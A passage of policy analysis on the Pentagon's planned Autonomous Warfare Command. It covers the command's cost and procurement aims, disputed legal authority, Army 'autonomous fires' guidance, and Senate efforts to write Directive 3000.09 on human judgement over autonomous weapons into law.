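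The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has more to do with cost and numbers than with reaction time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He was referring to how the military adopts new equipment. The approved mission statement, which Vincent quotes, includes building unmanned systems rapidly and "winning the cost exchange". The word "speed" thus covers both the seconds before a missile hits a ship and the months it takes to buy a drone. Slow procurement is a good reason to reform it, but it does not shorten the time a person has to approve an attack.

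The command may also differ from the one announced. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes it as still a concept and says the president can create it under existing law, though the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent, however, reports that creating the command requires authorisation from Congress. The Army has already issued guidance to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 financial year, but the term doesn't specify whether a person will approve each shot.

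According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while also emphasising human judgement and responsibility. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would write the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the senior review by revising its own policy. If the provision adopts the whole directive, it would also give legal force to the exemptions as widened in 2023.
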